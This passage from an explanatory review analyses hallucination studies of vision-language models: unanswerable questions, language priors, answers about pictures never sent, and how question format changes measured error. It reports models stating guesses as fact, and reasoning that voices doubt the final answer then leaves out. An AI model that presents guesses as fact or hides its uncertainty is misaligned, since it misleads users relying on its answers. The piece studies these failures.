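Other researchers have tested questions that cannot be answered from the picture, but they use similar names for different problems. "Unanswerable" may mean that the information is missing, that the question rests on a false assumption, or that it asks for an opinion.

HaloQuest, the 2024 test set by Wang and colleagues, includes questions with false premises, questions with insufficient context, and answerable questions about visually difficult images. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 12,158 questions of four types for *MoHoBench* and tested 28 models from 2024 and early 2025. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDI, an automated interviewer that questions a model about a picture over several turns.

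| Test and its own label | What is wrong with the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HaloQuest, insufficient context | The image lacks the information | GPT-4o 80.6% correct, Gemini 1.5 Pro 91.0% |
| MoHoBench, context dependent | The image lacks the information | 30.4% refused |
| MoHoBench, vague description | The question lacks the information | 12.2% refused |
| HaloQuest, false premise | It assumes something untrue | GPT-4o 68.5% correct, Gemini 1.5 Pro 80.4% |
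| MoHoBench, false premises | It assumes something untrue | 66.6% refused |
| CEDI, unanswerable | It assumes something untrue | Highest hallucination rate per turn |
| MoHoBench, subjective or philosophical | It asks for an opinion | 3.5% refused |

The MoHoBench figures in the table are averages for five open models on a sample of 1,000 questions. Across all 28 models and the full set of questions, the refusal rate averaged 21.3% and ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama 3.2 90B.

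Only the MoHoBench questions with vague descriptions test the kind of gap described at the start of this section. One is about the colour of "the thing behind them" in a photograph of elephants. The five models answered nearly nine out of ten such questions, but those answers were not necessarily hallucinations. A model could pick a rock behind the elephants and report its colour correctly. The model judge that counted refusals wasn't given the pictures, so it couldn't distinguish that answer from an invented one.

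The refusal rates for missing information have a similar problem. In the paper's opening example, the question is whether a shop's visitors are mostly locals or tourists. In one model's response, the lack of an American flag or English sign made locals seem more likely, and the conclusion was that "the answer is 'locals'". Zhu and colleagues class this response as dishonest, although it starts as a hedged guess from visible clues and only the conclusion presents the guess as fact.

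MoHoBench also makes models look worse than they would on a random set of unanswerable questions, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer. Some of the questions may have been answerable. When the researchers reviewed a sample of 100, they gave an average score of 2.63 out of 3 for whether the questions were unanswerable and fitted their category.

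In HaloQuest, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when information was missing than when the premise was false. In MoHoBench, the five models refused questions with false premises more than twice as often as questions with missing context. The results may differ partly because MoHoBench had already discarded the questions that strong models found easiest to refuse. The two benchmarks also tested different models. Together, their results don't establish which problem is harder.

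HaloQuest shows how much models had improved by 2024. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-13B, an open model, gave acceptable answers to only 2.3% of the false-premise questions and 2.5% of those with insufficient context, but 30.6% of those about visually difficult images. By then, the strongest models had more trouble seeing fine details than recognizing that a question had no answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.3% and 57.3% on the difficult images, well below their scores on the other two types, though these two models were tested only on pictures without people.

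### False premises in a conversation

CEDI measures hallucination more directly than MoHoBench does. GPT-4o acts as the interviewer, using a list of the objects in a picture with their attributes and relationships. It invents a realistic goal, such as finding the restroom in a restaurant, and then asks four types of question. Regular questions are about visible things, and follow-ups are about something the model has already described. Adversarial questions ask whether a plausible but absent object is there. Unanswerable questions assume something absent is there, such as "What is the man using to eat the cake?" when there is no man.

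Li and colleagues measure hallucination in each reply much as CHAIR does, by the share of mentioned objects that are not on the image's object list. A real object missing from the list would therefore count as a hallucination. In a comparison of five open models from 2023 to 2025, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the rate was highest for unanswerable questions. The paper shows the rates in a chart without exact figures.

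CEDI's result is consistent with MoHoBench, where models refused false-premise questions more often than any other type of unanswerable question. CEDI compares false-premise questions mainly with answerable ones, and a model may reject most false premises but still hallucinate more on them than on ordinary questions.

Removing the adversarial and unanswerable questions changed CEDI's overall results only modestly. Averaged over three models, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 48.6% to 45.2% on the CHAIR measure, but rose from 22.2% to 24.3% on the similar measure that CEDI uses for single replies. Models therefore hallucinated a good deal even when the questions were reasonable.

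Models hallucinated more when they could see the earlier questions and their own replies. When they saw each question on its own, the hallucination rate was mostly between 21% and 25%. With the earlier conversation included, it began near 26% and rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation. An early mistake can become part of the evidence for later answers. If a model wrongly says that a man is eating cake, the next question about him no longer seems to have a false premise.

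### Adding noise to an unanswerable question

Zhu and colleagues also combined unanswerable questions with damaged images, adding two kinds of random noise to the pictures in the 1,000-question sample. All five models refused less often with the noisy images, by between 1.4 and 8.4 percentage points, even though they could see less. Reducing the contrast had a smaller and less consistent effect, with refusals rising for three models and falling slightly for two.

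The researchers suggest that a noisy picture still contains enough recognizable patterns to make a model overconfident in its interpretation of the scene. They didn't test that explanation, and a lower refusal rate doesn't show how many of the extra answers were invented. But the result suggests that users can't count on a model to answer more cautiously when a photograph is bad.

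## Why do models answer instead of saying that they cannot tell?

When a model names the wrong soup from a blurred label, the language prior explains fairly well why it chose that soup. Researchers disagree more about why it didn't say that it was guessing, partly because a model's internal activity can reflect a missing or useless picture even when its answer doesn't mention the problem.

### When the prior decides

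Suppose that, from text alone, a model treats "tomato" as four times as likely as "lentil" after "a can of". A sharp label might favour "lentil" by 100 to 1, making the combined odds 25 to 1 for "lentil". If blur reduces the label's evidence for "lentil" to 2 to 1, the same text-based prior outweighs it, and the combined odds become 2 to 1 for "tomato". Real models don't simply multiply two ratios, but weaker visual evidence should likewise shift their answers towards what the text makes likely.

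In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added more and more random noise to a photograph of a black banana and tracked the probability of each colour word. "Black" became less likely, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas. With distorted pictures, models were also more likely to hallucinate objects, such as a dining table, that are common in the COCO photographs or often appear beside an object in the picture. The team used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all from 2023.

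Leng and colleagues then tried to subtract the prior. Their method, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on the original picture and on a noisy copy. For each candidate token it combines the two logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit from original image − a × logit from distorted image

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and the team used a = 1. In this invented example, a photograph shows a bowl of soup with a fork beside it, where a model would expect a spoon:

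| Candidate | Original image | Distorted image | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spoon" (expected) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 |
| "fork" (true) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.6 = 3.0 |

Noise in the image barely changes the logit for "spoon", which comes mostly from expectation, but sharply lowers the logit for "fork", which depends on seeing the fork. If these were the only candidates, the subtraction would raise the probability of "fork" from 45% to 71%. To keep the subtraction from promoting absurd words, the method discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability on the original image.

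### Does subtracting the prior work?

Leng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, the yes/no test of object hallucination. If the gains came from removing the prior, they would support the idea that the prior causes hallucinations. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the gains are misleading. Later work looked inside the model to see what the subtraction does.

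Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with "yes". The object was absent in 257 of them and present in 3,453. A useful correction would push the model away from "yes" mainly when the object was absent. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a stronger push than a randomly chosen correct answer. The AUROC was 0.523, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect separation.

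The method pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes", so noise had made the model less likely to say "yes" about those absent objects. This is the opposite of what the banana example suggests. Part of the reason may be that the researchers selected questions the model had answered "yes" to on the clean image, where the score for "yes" could fall further than it could rise.

The captions tell a similar story. The figures below are the shares of captions that mention at least one absent object.

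| Way of choosing tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Always the most likely token | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Always choosing the most likely token worked better than the correction for all three models. On LLaVA, replacing the correction with random numbers of similar size lowered the rate to 51.4%. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the benefits came from less random token choices, and on POPE from a general shift in the model's tendency to answer "yes".

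*CONCOR* (2026) makes the related point that the correction helps only when it raises the supported candidate relative to the unsupported one, as it does in the fork example. These results weaken the case for the correction more than the case for a language prior. A noisy picture still contains some evidence about which objects are present, so it doesn't measure the prior alone, and the subtraction removes some of that evidence too.

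### Priors also help models read poor pictures

A prior that favours the usual answer is often right. The benchmark *LanP* (Wu, Niu et al., 2025) tests whether models can use context to recognize things that are hard to see. Its 170 pictures include a train blurred by its own motion, cars in heavy rain, a horse mostly hidden behind another horse, and a tiny tennis ball. The platform and tracks suggest a train, and the number of visible legs suggests a second horse.

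Each picture comes with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A model earns credit only if it gets both right, so random guessing would score 25%. Wu and colleagues tested 25 models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Blurred | Rain, darkness and similar | Partly hidden | Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 78.0% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
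| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.0% | 68.0% | 37.5% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o got both questions right for 47 of the 50 blurred pictures. Wu and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't simply weaken language priors to avoid hallucination, because models need them in scenes like these. But the study doesn't measure how much the priors contributed, because it never compared the same model with a stronger and a weaker prior. GPT-4o may also have recognized some of the blurred objects directly.

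The same process can therefore lead a model to recognize a blurred train from its platform, or to hallucinate, as when it states "tomato soup" as fact because the label is red.

### Descriptions of pictures that were never sent

The most extreme test of the prior is to send no picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about pictures in 20 categories, from everyday scenes to medical scans, and gave them to models without the pictures. They define a mirage as a model describing the missing picture without expressing doubt or saying that it is missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than the strongest public models of December 2026.

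On average, these models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. With added instructions that are common in benchmark tests, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. The descriptions included licence plates, expiry dates and diagnoses. When asked 200 times to diagnose each of several kinds of missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result.

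Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for cases where a model treats an input as real when nobody provided it. They distinguish this from hallucination, which they define as adding unsupported details to a real input. The experiment shows that a model can produce a detailed visual description from a question alone, so a confident description isn't evidence that the model used a picture.

The 60% mirage rate could be higher or lower than the hallucination rate for poor photographs. A blurred soup label still provides some evidence, and the visible blur gives the model a reason to hedge. But a half-legible photograph can look normal enough that a model doesn't treat anything as missing. Similarly, the ClueProbe models refused less often when an ordinary clip lacked a detail than when the clip was blank.

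In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour when the picture was present. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the picture. They labelled the response mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model had said that it needed the picture. They then found paraphrases of a question that produced both kinds of response to the same picture.

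They analysed these pairs with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On radiology questions, a probe that used one response at a time was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, where chance is 50%. Probes that used the difference between the two responses in a pair reached 97.4% and 96.0%.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. A model may go straight from the question to a likely answer, or it may form internal representations of visual content that isn't there. They haven't tested either mechanism by changing the activations. The labels are only a rough guide, because a model may read a scan properly and still give the same answer it would have guessed without the scan.

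### What happens to confidence?

In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become less sure of themselves as medical images get worse. They damaged scans and photographs in 18 ways, at two levels set by radiologists, and asked 40 models multiple-choice questions. Ten of the models specialize in medicine, and the rest are general models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All are older than the strongest public models of December 2026.

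The team asked each question ten times and measured confidence by how well the answers agreed:

confidence = 1 − entropy of the answers ÷ logarithm of the number of options

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. With four options, ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, a nine-to-one split gives 0.77, and an even split between two options gives 0.50. A model that repeats the same wrong answer therefore counts as fully confident, however it words that answer.

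Liu and colleagues found that this confidence stayed high as accuracy fell, and compared the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. But accuracy fell by only about three points on average, to 36.6%. Their criterion is also easy to meet, because it requires only that accuracy fall while the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same or grows. A model whose confidence fell exactly as far as its accuracy would still qualify.

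Radiologists had also removed any image in which the damage completely hid the features needed for an answer. Models could reasonably give consistent answers to the remaining questions, since the evidence was still there. The study is better evidence that models are overconfident about medical images in general than that they ignore missing evidence.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave models the option to abstain. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and confidently, then damaged each image in steps until it was completely black. They set a threshold at the first step where the share of confident, correct answers fell to the score a model could get by always choosing the most common answer in the sample. They call it "mirage" when a model still answers at that threshold.

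Of the three models screened, only MedGemma, a medical model from Google, could be analysed properly. LLaVA-Med gave the same letter for nearly every image, and Ovis either abstained on almost everything or repeated one letter. The table gives MedGemma's results at the threshold.

| Images | Damage | Still answered | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | Noise | 64.8% | 37.9% |
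| Retina photographs | Blur | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 100.0% | 63.6% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Radiology, yes/no questions | Noise | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology, yes/no questions | Blur | 86.7% | 19.5% |

The rates of continued answering range from 16% to 100%, but they aren't hallucination rates. On the noisy radiology images, MedGemma still answered 67.2% of the questions correctly at the threshold. Hao and Floresca say that their measure doesn't prove that an answer is unsupported or independent of the image.

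The order of the options also mattered. When the abstention option came last, MedGemma abstained on every retina photograph that the researchers had replaced with a black image. It abstained on none of them when the option came first or in the middle. A model's apparent caution on a multiple-choice test can therefore depend on where the abstention option appears.

### Signals inside the model

Hao and Floresca also trained probes to predict whether MedGemma would answer or abstain at the threshold. At the last token of the prompt, the probes reached AUROC values between 0.895 and 0.994. These scores are weaker evidence of hidden doubt than they seem, because the probes predicted the model's own choice just before it was made. They didn't test whether the model had detected missing evidence when it went on to answer.

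*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this more directly with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. The outcome is clear in one version, while the other is unanswerable because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before unpredictable objects settle, or the question is about something that can't be determined from the video. The table shows how often five of the 16 models abstained, first with a plain prompt and then with one that told them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

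| Model | Unanswerable, plain prompt | Unanswerable, "I don't know" prompt | Answerable, "I don't know" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% |

The instruction made these models abstain much more often on unanswerable questions, and it caused few mistaken abstentions in four of them. Those four could evidently tell many of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones. With the plain prompt, no model abstained on more than about a quarter of the questions whose outcome was hidden behind a wall.

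Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on one kind of problem and tested them on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on videos with walls separated answerable from unanswerable versions of the unpredictable videos with an AUROC of 0.757. Its AUROC was almost the same, 0.756, on videos where the model had answered instead of abstaining. Across all 12 combinations of training and test sets, AUROC ranged from 0.573 to 0.913. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer of the network for each combination.

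Pushing Qwen3-VL-8B's activations in the "unanswerable" direction raised its abstention rate on answerable videos from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the plain prompt. In LLaVA-Video-7B, the push raised abstention from 13% to 50% even with the plain prompt. The signal can influence abstention in both models, but the plain prompt seems to block its effect only in Qwen.

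Some models express doubt in their reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 invented answers from each of several models and found this in 17% to 24% of the reasoning texts from models that reason before answering. Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more often, but Qwen3-VL's reasoning version abstained less often than its ordinary version.

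### Split beliefs and a corrected result

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced pictures with black images and looked at what changed in nine open models. They measured whether sentences such as "The image is completely black" became more probable, and whether the black image changed the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. Then they checked whether the model answered or refused. Each model received 1,000 questions, which gives these results for 9,000 cases:

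| Result with the black image | Share |
|---|---|
| Sentences admitting the problem became little or no more probable | 5.6% |
| They became more probable, but the answer's probabilities changed little | 18.6% |
| Both changed, but the model gave an answer anyway | 28.1% |
| Both changed, and the model refused or said that the image was blank | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan describe the 28.1% as "split beliefs", because the black image affected the model's probabilities but the answer didn't reflect it. An earlier version of the paper put this share at 75.9%, using a test that compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of a stock refusal. A model's own reply is nearly always more probable, even when it is a refusal, so the test counted thousands of refusals as invented answers.

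The corrected figure still depends on the threshold the researchers chose for a large enough change in probabilities. Other reasonable thresholds gave figures between 14.7% and 35.8%. The models also differed widely. Pixtral-12B had split beliefs in 71.8% of cases, while Qwen3-VL refused in 92.7% (the 8B version) or 98.0% (the 32B version).

Probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. That isn't surprising, since a black image is so different from a photograph. Hong and Quan claim only that the activations reflect the missing picture, not that the models use this signal to determine their answers.

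### Models may answer because training rewards it

A simpler explanation is that models answer because their training and tests give them little reason to do anything else. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the standard training method, which shows a model a picture, a question and an answer, and adjusts it to make that answer more probable. They calculate how much worse a model does, at best, if it ignores the picture:

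extra loss = uncertainty about the answer given the question − uncertainty given the question and the picture

Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and 5% are green, and that the picture always shows the colour. Ignoring the picture then raises the average loss by 0.20 (using natural logarithms). If half the bananas were yellow and half were green, it would raise the loss by 0.69. Training therefore does less to make a model use the picture when the answer is easy to guess.

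Ahmed and colleagues also argue that models can't learn how to respond to missing or mismatched pictures because training never covers them. That overstates the gap for the field as a whole, since VizWiz contains thousands of unanswerable questions, but a model that has seen few such examples has had little chance to learn to reply "I can't tell" when the evidence is poor. When Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to decline questions paired with blank and wrong pictures, the rate of unsupported answers to such questions fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%, although the models also refused some questions they could have answered.

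Scoring can also encourage models to answer when they cannot tell. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right. Tests with open-ended answers can have the same flaw, as in the study of product photographs, where admissions of uncertainty counted as errors.

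Accuracy also does not show whether a model used the picture. Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from six standard benchmarks, and four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. Developers who choose a model by such scores could easily favour one that guesses well.

The training explanation can also explain why allowing models to say "I don't know" makes such a difference, and why caution doesn't simply increase with size. In Hong and Quan's study, split beliefs were more common in Qwen2.5-VL-72B (40.1%) than in the 7B version (25.5%), but almost disappeared in Qwen3-VL. Hong and Quan suspect that later training caused the drop, although other things also changed between the two generations. Pramono and colleagues also suggest that some models learned from rewards that favoured committed answers and didn't penalize speculation.

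This explanation is compatible with the internal signals. A model can carry information that a picture is useless without having learned to abstain in response, and this doesn't require anything like a belief that the model chooses to hide. But training models to abstain wouldn't be enough for all of them, because some seem to lack the signal. In 42.8% of cases, the black image barely raised the probability of Molmo2-4B acknowledging the problem.

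It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary poor photographs, because most of the evidence about internal signals comes from black images, simulated videos and medical images. A half-legible soup label is harder because the model has to determine whether the remaining letters and colours are enough to name the flavour, and no one has yet used a probe to test whether its activations contain that information.

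## Why do open-ended answers show more hallucination than multiple-choice answers?

When the flavour on a soup label is too blurred for a model to read, random guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question are still correct about a quarter of the time. If the model has to name the flavour from the same image without being given options, its guess is more likely to be wrong, and its answer may include other invented details.

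Part of the gap between the formats therefore comes from scoring. The rest comes from real changes in what models write, which can increase or decrease hallucination depending on the options the question offers.

### Scores that include lucky guesses

Take a model that knows the answers to 25% of a test's questions and guesses the rest at random. If each question has n options, its expected accuracy is:

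accuracy = share known + (1 − share known) ÷ n

| Format | Known | Lucky guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | 25% | close to 0% | about 25% |
| Four options | 25% | 18.75% | about 44% |
| Yes/no | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

In every row, the model answers 75% of the questions without knowing the answer. Lucky guesses stated as fact are still hallucinations, so the model hallucinates equally often in all three formats. However, the multiple-choice test counts only 56% of its answers as wrong, and the yes/no test only 37.5%.

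The formula also works in reverse, as a rough correction for guessing:

share known = (accuracy − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

The correction assumes that guesses are random. The corrected figure is too high if the model can rule out some options, and too low if the wrong options are especially tempting.

### Longer answers contain more claims

A multiple-choice answer makes one claim, while a description of a photograph may make 20. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is:

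hallucination rate = 1 − 0.97^(number of claims)

| Claims in the answer | Answers with at least one false claim | False claims as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 3% |
| 20 | 46% | 3% |
| 50 | 78% | 3% |

The model is equally reliable about each detail in every row. Its hallucination rate rises only because the rate counts whole answers rather than individual details. The higher rate matters to a user who needs the entire description to be right, but it doesn't show that giving open-ended answers makes a model less accurate.

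Real errors aren't independent. If a model mistakes a kitchen for a restaurant, it may go on to invent a waiter and a menu. This concentrates false claims in fewer answers, so fewer than 46% of answers would contain an error if the same 3% of claims were false on average.

Models may also become less accurate as they write. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that a model attends less to the image as its answer grows. That would be an effect of length on the model itself, in addition to the arithmetic.

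Small changes in a prompt can change the length of the answer. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image." and found that some models' average response lengths differed greatly between the two. Differences in hallucination rates between models can therefore partly reflect differences in answer length.

### The same pictures in three formats

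The fairest way to compare the formats is to ask about the same picture in each. Zhou and colleagues did this with about 4,700 images and 50,000 questions. Some questions were about ordinary photographs they had edited to remove an expected object, such as a skateboard's wheels, or to give an object an unlikely property. Others asked what had changed between two pictures, or how many objects a crowded picture contained.

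Every picture came with yes/no, multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The 13 models all have open weights and are older than the strongest public models of December 2026. The last two columns include the correction for guessing, which assumes four options per multiple-choice question.

| Task | Short answer | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Multiple choice, corrected | Yes/no, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
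| Missing object | 22.1% | 50.4% | 61.5% | 34% | 23% |
| Altered property | 19.1% | 64.9% | 67.0% | 53% | 34% |
| Change between two pictures | 27.5% | 64.7% | 58.9% | 53% | 18% |
| Counting | 28.4% | 52.4% | 67.2% | 37% | 34% |

Guessing could explain almost all of the gap between short answers and yes/no questions about missing objects. It explains less of the gap between short answers and multiple choice, where multiple choice still scores 8 to 34 points higher after correcting for guessing.

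Zhou and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination and attribute the low short-answer scores to weak visual grounding. But the questions also differ between formats. One of the four short-answer questions about a missing object asks whether the picture shows that object or something absurd. For example, it asks whether a hot dog without mustard has mustard or a bicycle on it. The correct answer is "neither", which the question doesn't offer as an option, and including this question lowers the short-answer average.

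Some questions have nearly the same wording with and without answer options, so they allow a closer comparison. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the models replied without step-by-step reasoning.

| Question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-VL-32B | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the altered property, own words | 65.9% | 68.5% | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Same question, four options | 17.9% | 19.2% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
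| Say what is where the missing object was, own words | 67.0% | 66.8% | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Same question, four options | 63.9% | 74.2% | 37.5% | 54.8% |
| Describe the missing object, own words | 92.0% | 92.8% | 61.6% | 96.9% |
| Same question, with an option saying it isn't there | 18.5% | 14.7% | 13.6% | 68.7% |

The table leaves out Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-26B because their published results look wrong. On every question about missing objects, the 72B model's error rate is 0.83 or 0.84 times that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-26B's rates are all close to 1.07 times those of InternVL3-8B. Separate measurements wouldn't differ by such a constant ratio. The averages in the previous table include both models, but leaving them out would probably change little because their rates are similar to the others'.

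### How the options help

The altered-property questions show the most consistent gap. In one example, the researchers edited a round rope to look flat, and the options for its shape were "thin and round", "triangle", "star-like" and "flat and ribbon-like". A triangular or star-shaped rope is implausible, so the real choice is between the usual shape and the one in the picture.

Suppose Qwen3.5-27B always ruled out the two silly options and picked at random between the other two when it couldn't identify the right answer. To be wrong on only 17.9% of the multiple-choice questions, it would have to answer about 64% of them correctly without guessing. It got only 34% right when it had to write its own answers, so lucky guesses can't account for the whole difference between the two formats.

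The correct option may help the model notice the odd detail. The scoring may also be too strict. A model judge compared each short answer with the researchers' description of the edit, so an accurate description of the rope in different words could count as a hallucination. The published results don't show how much each factor contributes.

The wrong options were harder to rule out when the question was about a missing object. For a hot dog without mustard, the three wrong options described a broken line of mustard, a continuous line and a thick glob. All three are plausible unless the model detects that the mustard is missing. On missing-object questions, Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse with multiple choice than when it answered in its own words. Its multiple-choice error rate was 74.2%, about what random guessing would produce.

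The last pair of rows is the most relevant to hallucination. The short-answer question falsely assumed there was mustard and asked about its texture. Qwen3.5-27B failed to reject this premise 92.0% of the time when giving a short answer, but only 18.5% of the time when one of the multiple-choice options said there was no mustard.

Models reject a false premise more often when the question presents rejection as an acceptable answer, as with refusals in ClueProbe. The low error rate may overstate how well they detect false premises, because the object is absent from every edited picture. A model that favoured options beginning "There is no" would do well without checking the image.

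### A 75-point drop on chest X-rays

The largest reported effect of changing the question comes from *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026). Wang and Li showed six models 856 chest X-rays and asked them to describe all visible findings, answer a yes/no question about one finding with a brief explanation, and list possible diagnoses. All six are older than the strongest public models of December 2026.

A program searched each answer for 12 kinds of abnormality and compared the result with labels taken from radiologists' reports. An answer counted as hallucinated if it added or omitted a finding. The table compares the first two kinds of question and gives the average length in characters.

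| Model | Full description | One finding | Drop in points | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 74.9 | 1,229 → 187 |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 63.3 | 1,609 → 367 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 60.8 | 1,384 → 396 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 57.1 | 2,084 → 339 |
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 51.5 | 128 → 82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 18.2 | 1,271 → 207 |

Wang and Li recommend targeted questions as the most cost-effective first defence against hallucination. But the hallucination rates for targeted questions and full descriptions measure different things, because a full description can be wrong about any of 12 findings, while an answer to a targeted question is mainly about one.

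BiomedCLIP doesn't write text. It compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports close matches, and the prompt doesn't affect the matching. Its hallucination rate still fell by 51.5 points, so most of that fall must come from checking fewer findings.

The length formula gives a similar result for GPT-5.1. If the model had an independent 15.6% chance of being wrong about each of 12 findings, 86.9% of its descriptions would contain an error, which matches its actual rate. That 15.6% is well below its 29.8% error rate on targeted questions. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because most findings are absent from most X-rays and a description gets those right by not mentioning them. But the calculation shows that GPT-5.1's descriptions could contain errors this often even if the model were no less accurate about each finding when it writes freely.

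The low hallucination rates on targeted questions can also be misleading. The correct answer was "yes" for 79% of these questions, so a model that always said "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest reported rates, but they answered "yes" almost every time and barely used the image to decide. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on present and absent findings, was 52.7% and 50.0%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate but a balanced accuracy of 74.2%.

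The full-description rates also include omissions, which aren't hallucinations. Across all models and questions, Wang and Li counted 22,560 invented findings, 13,542 omitted ones, and smaller numbers of other errors. They don't give a separate rate of invented findings for each kind of question.

Longer answers were more likely to contain hallucinations, but this link was weaker among answers to the same kind of question. Across all answers, a randomly chosen hallucinated answer was longer than a randomly chosen answer without hallucinations 78% of the time. This fell to 65% among full descriptions and to 45%, slightly worse than chance, among answers to targeted questions. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest descriptions but had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Flash or InternVL2, so length alone doesn't determine how often a model makes mistakes.

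### When the options make models worse

Multiple-choice options can also put a wrong answer in front of the model. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *V-FAT* with about 800 pictures, writing a multiple-choice and an open-ended version of each picture's question. Some questions were neutral and asked about strange scenes. Others included a false statement about an ordinary picture, and the hardest combined a strange scene with a statement that it was normal.

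The 12 models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all older than the strongest public models of December 2026. The researchers sorted the answers into those that matched the picture, those that matched the misleading expectation, and other errors.

| Answer | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the picture | 59.0% | 49.5% |
| Matches the misleading expectation | 31.9% | 17.1% |
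| Other error | about 9% | 33.3% |

Models followed the misleading expectation almost twice as often in multiple choice as in open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the options strengthen the effect of the language prior and the misleading prompt. That is plausible, but multiple choice also limits the ways a model can be wrong. The misleading answer accounts for about 78% of the multiple-choice errors, compared with 34% of the open-ended errors. A model that couldn't interpret the picture might choose the misleading option because few others were available.

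The open-ended answers contained more errors overall. The "other" group could include invented details, vague replies and correct answers with unexpected wording, so its share of answers isn't a hallucination rate. The breakdown also doesn't match the paper's main accuracy results, which average about 73% for multiple-choice and 61% for open-ended answers. The breakdown may cover a different set of answers.

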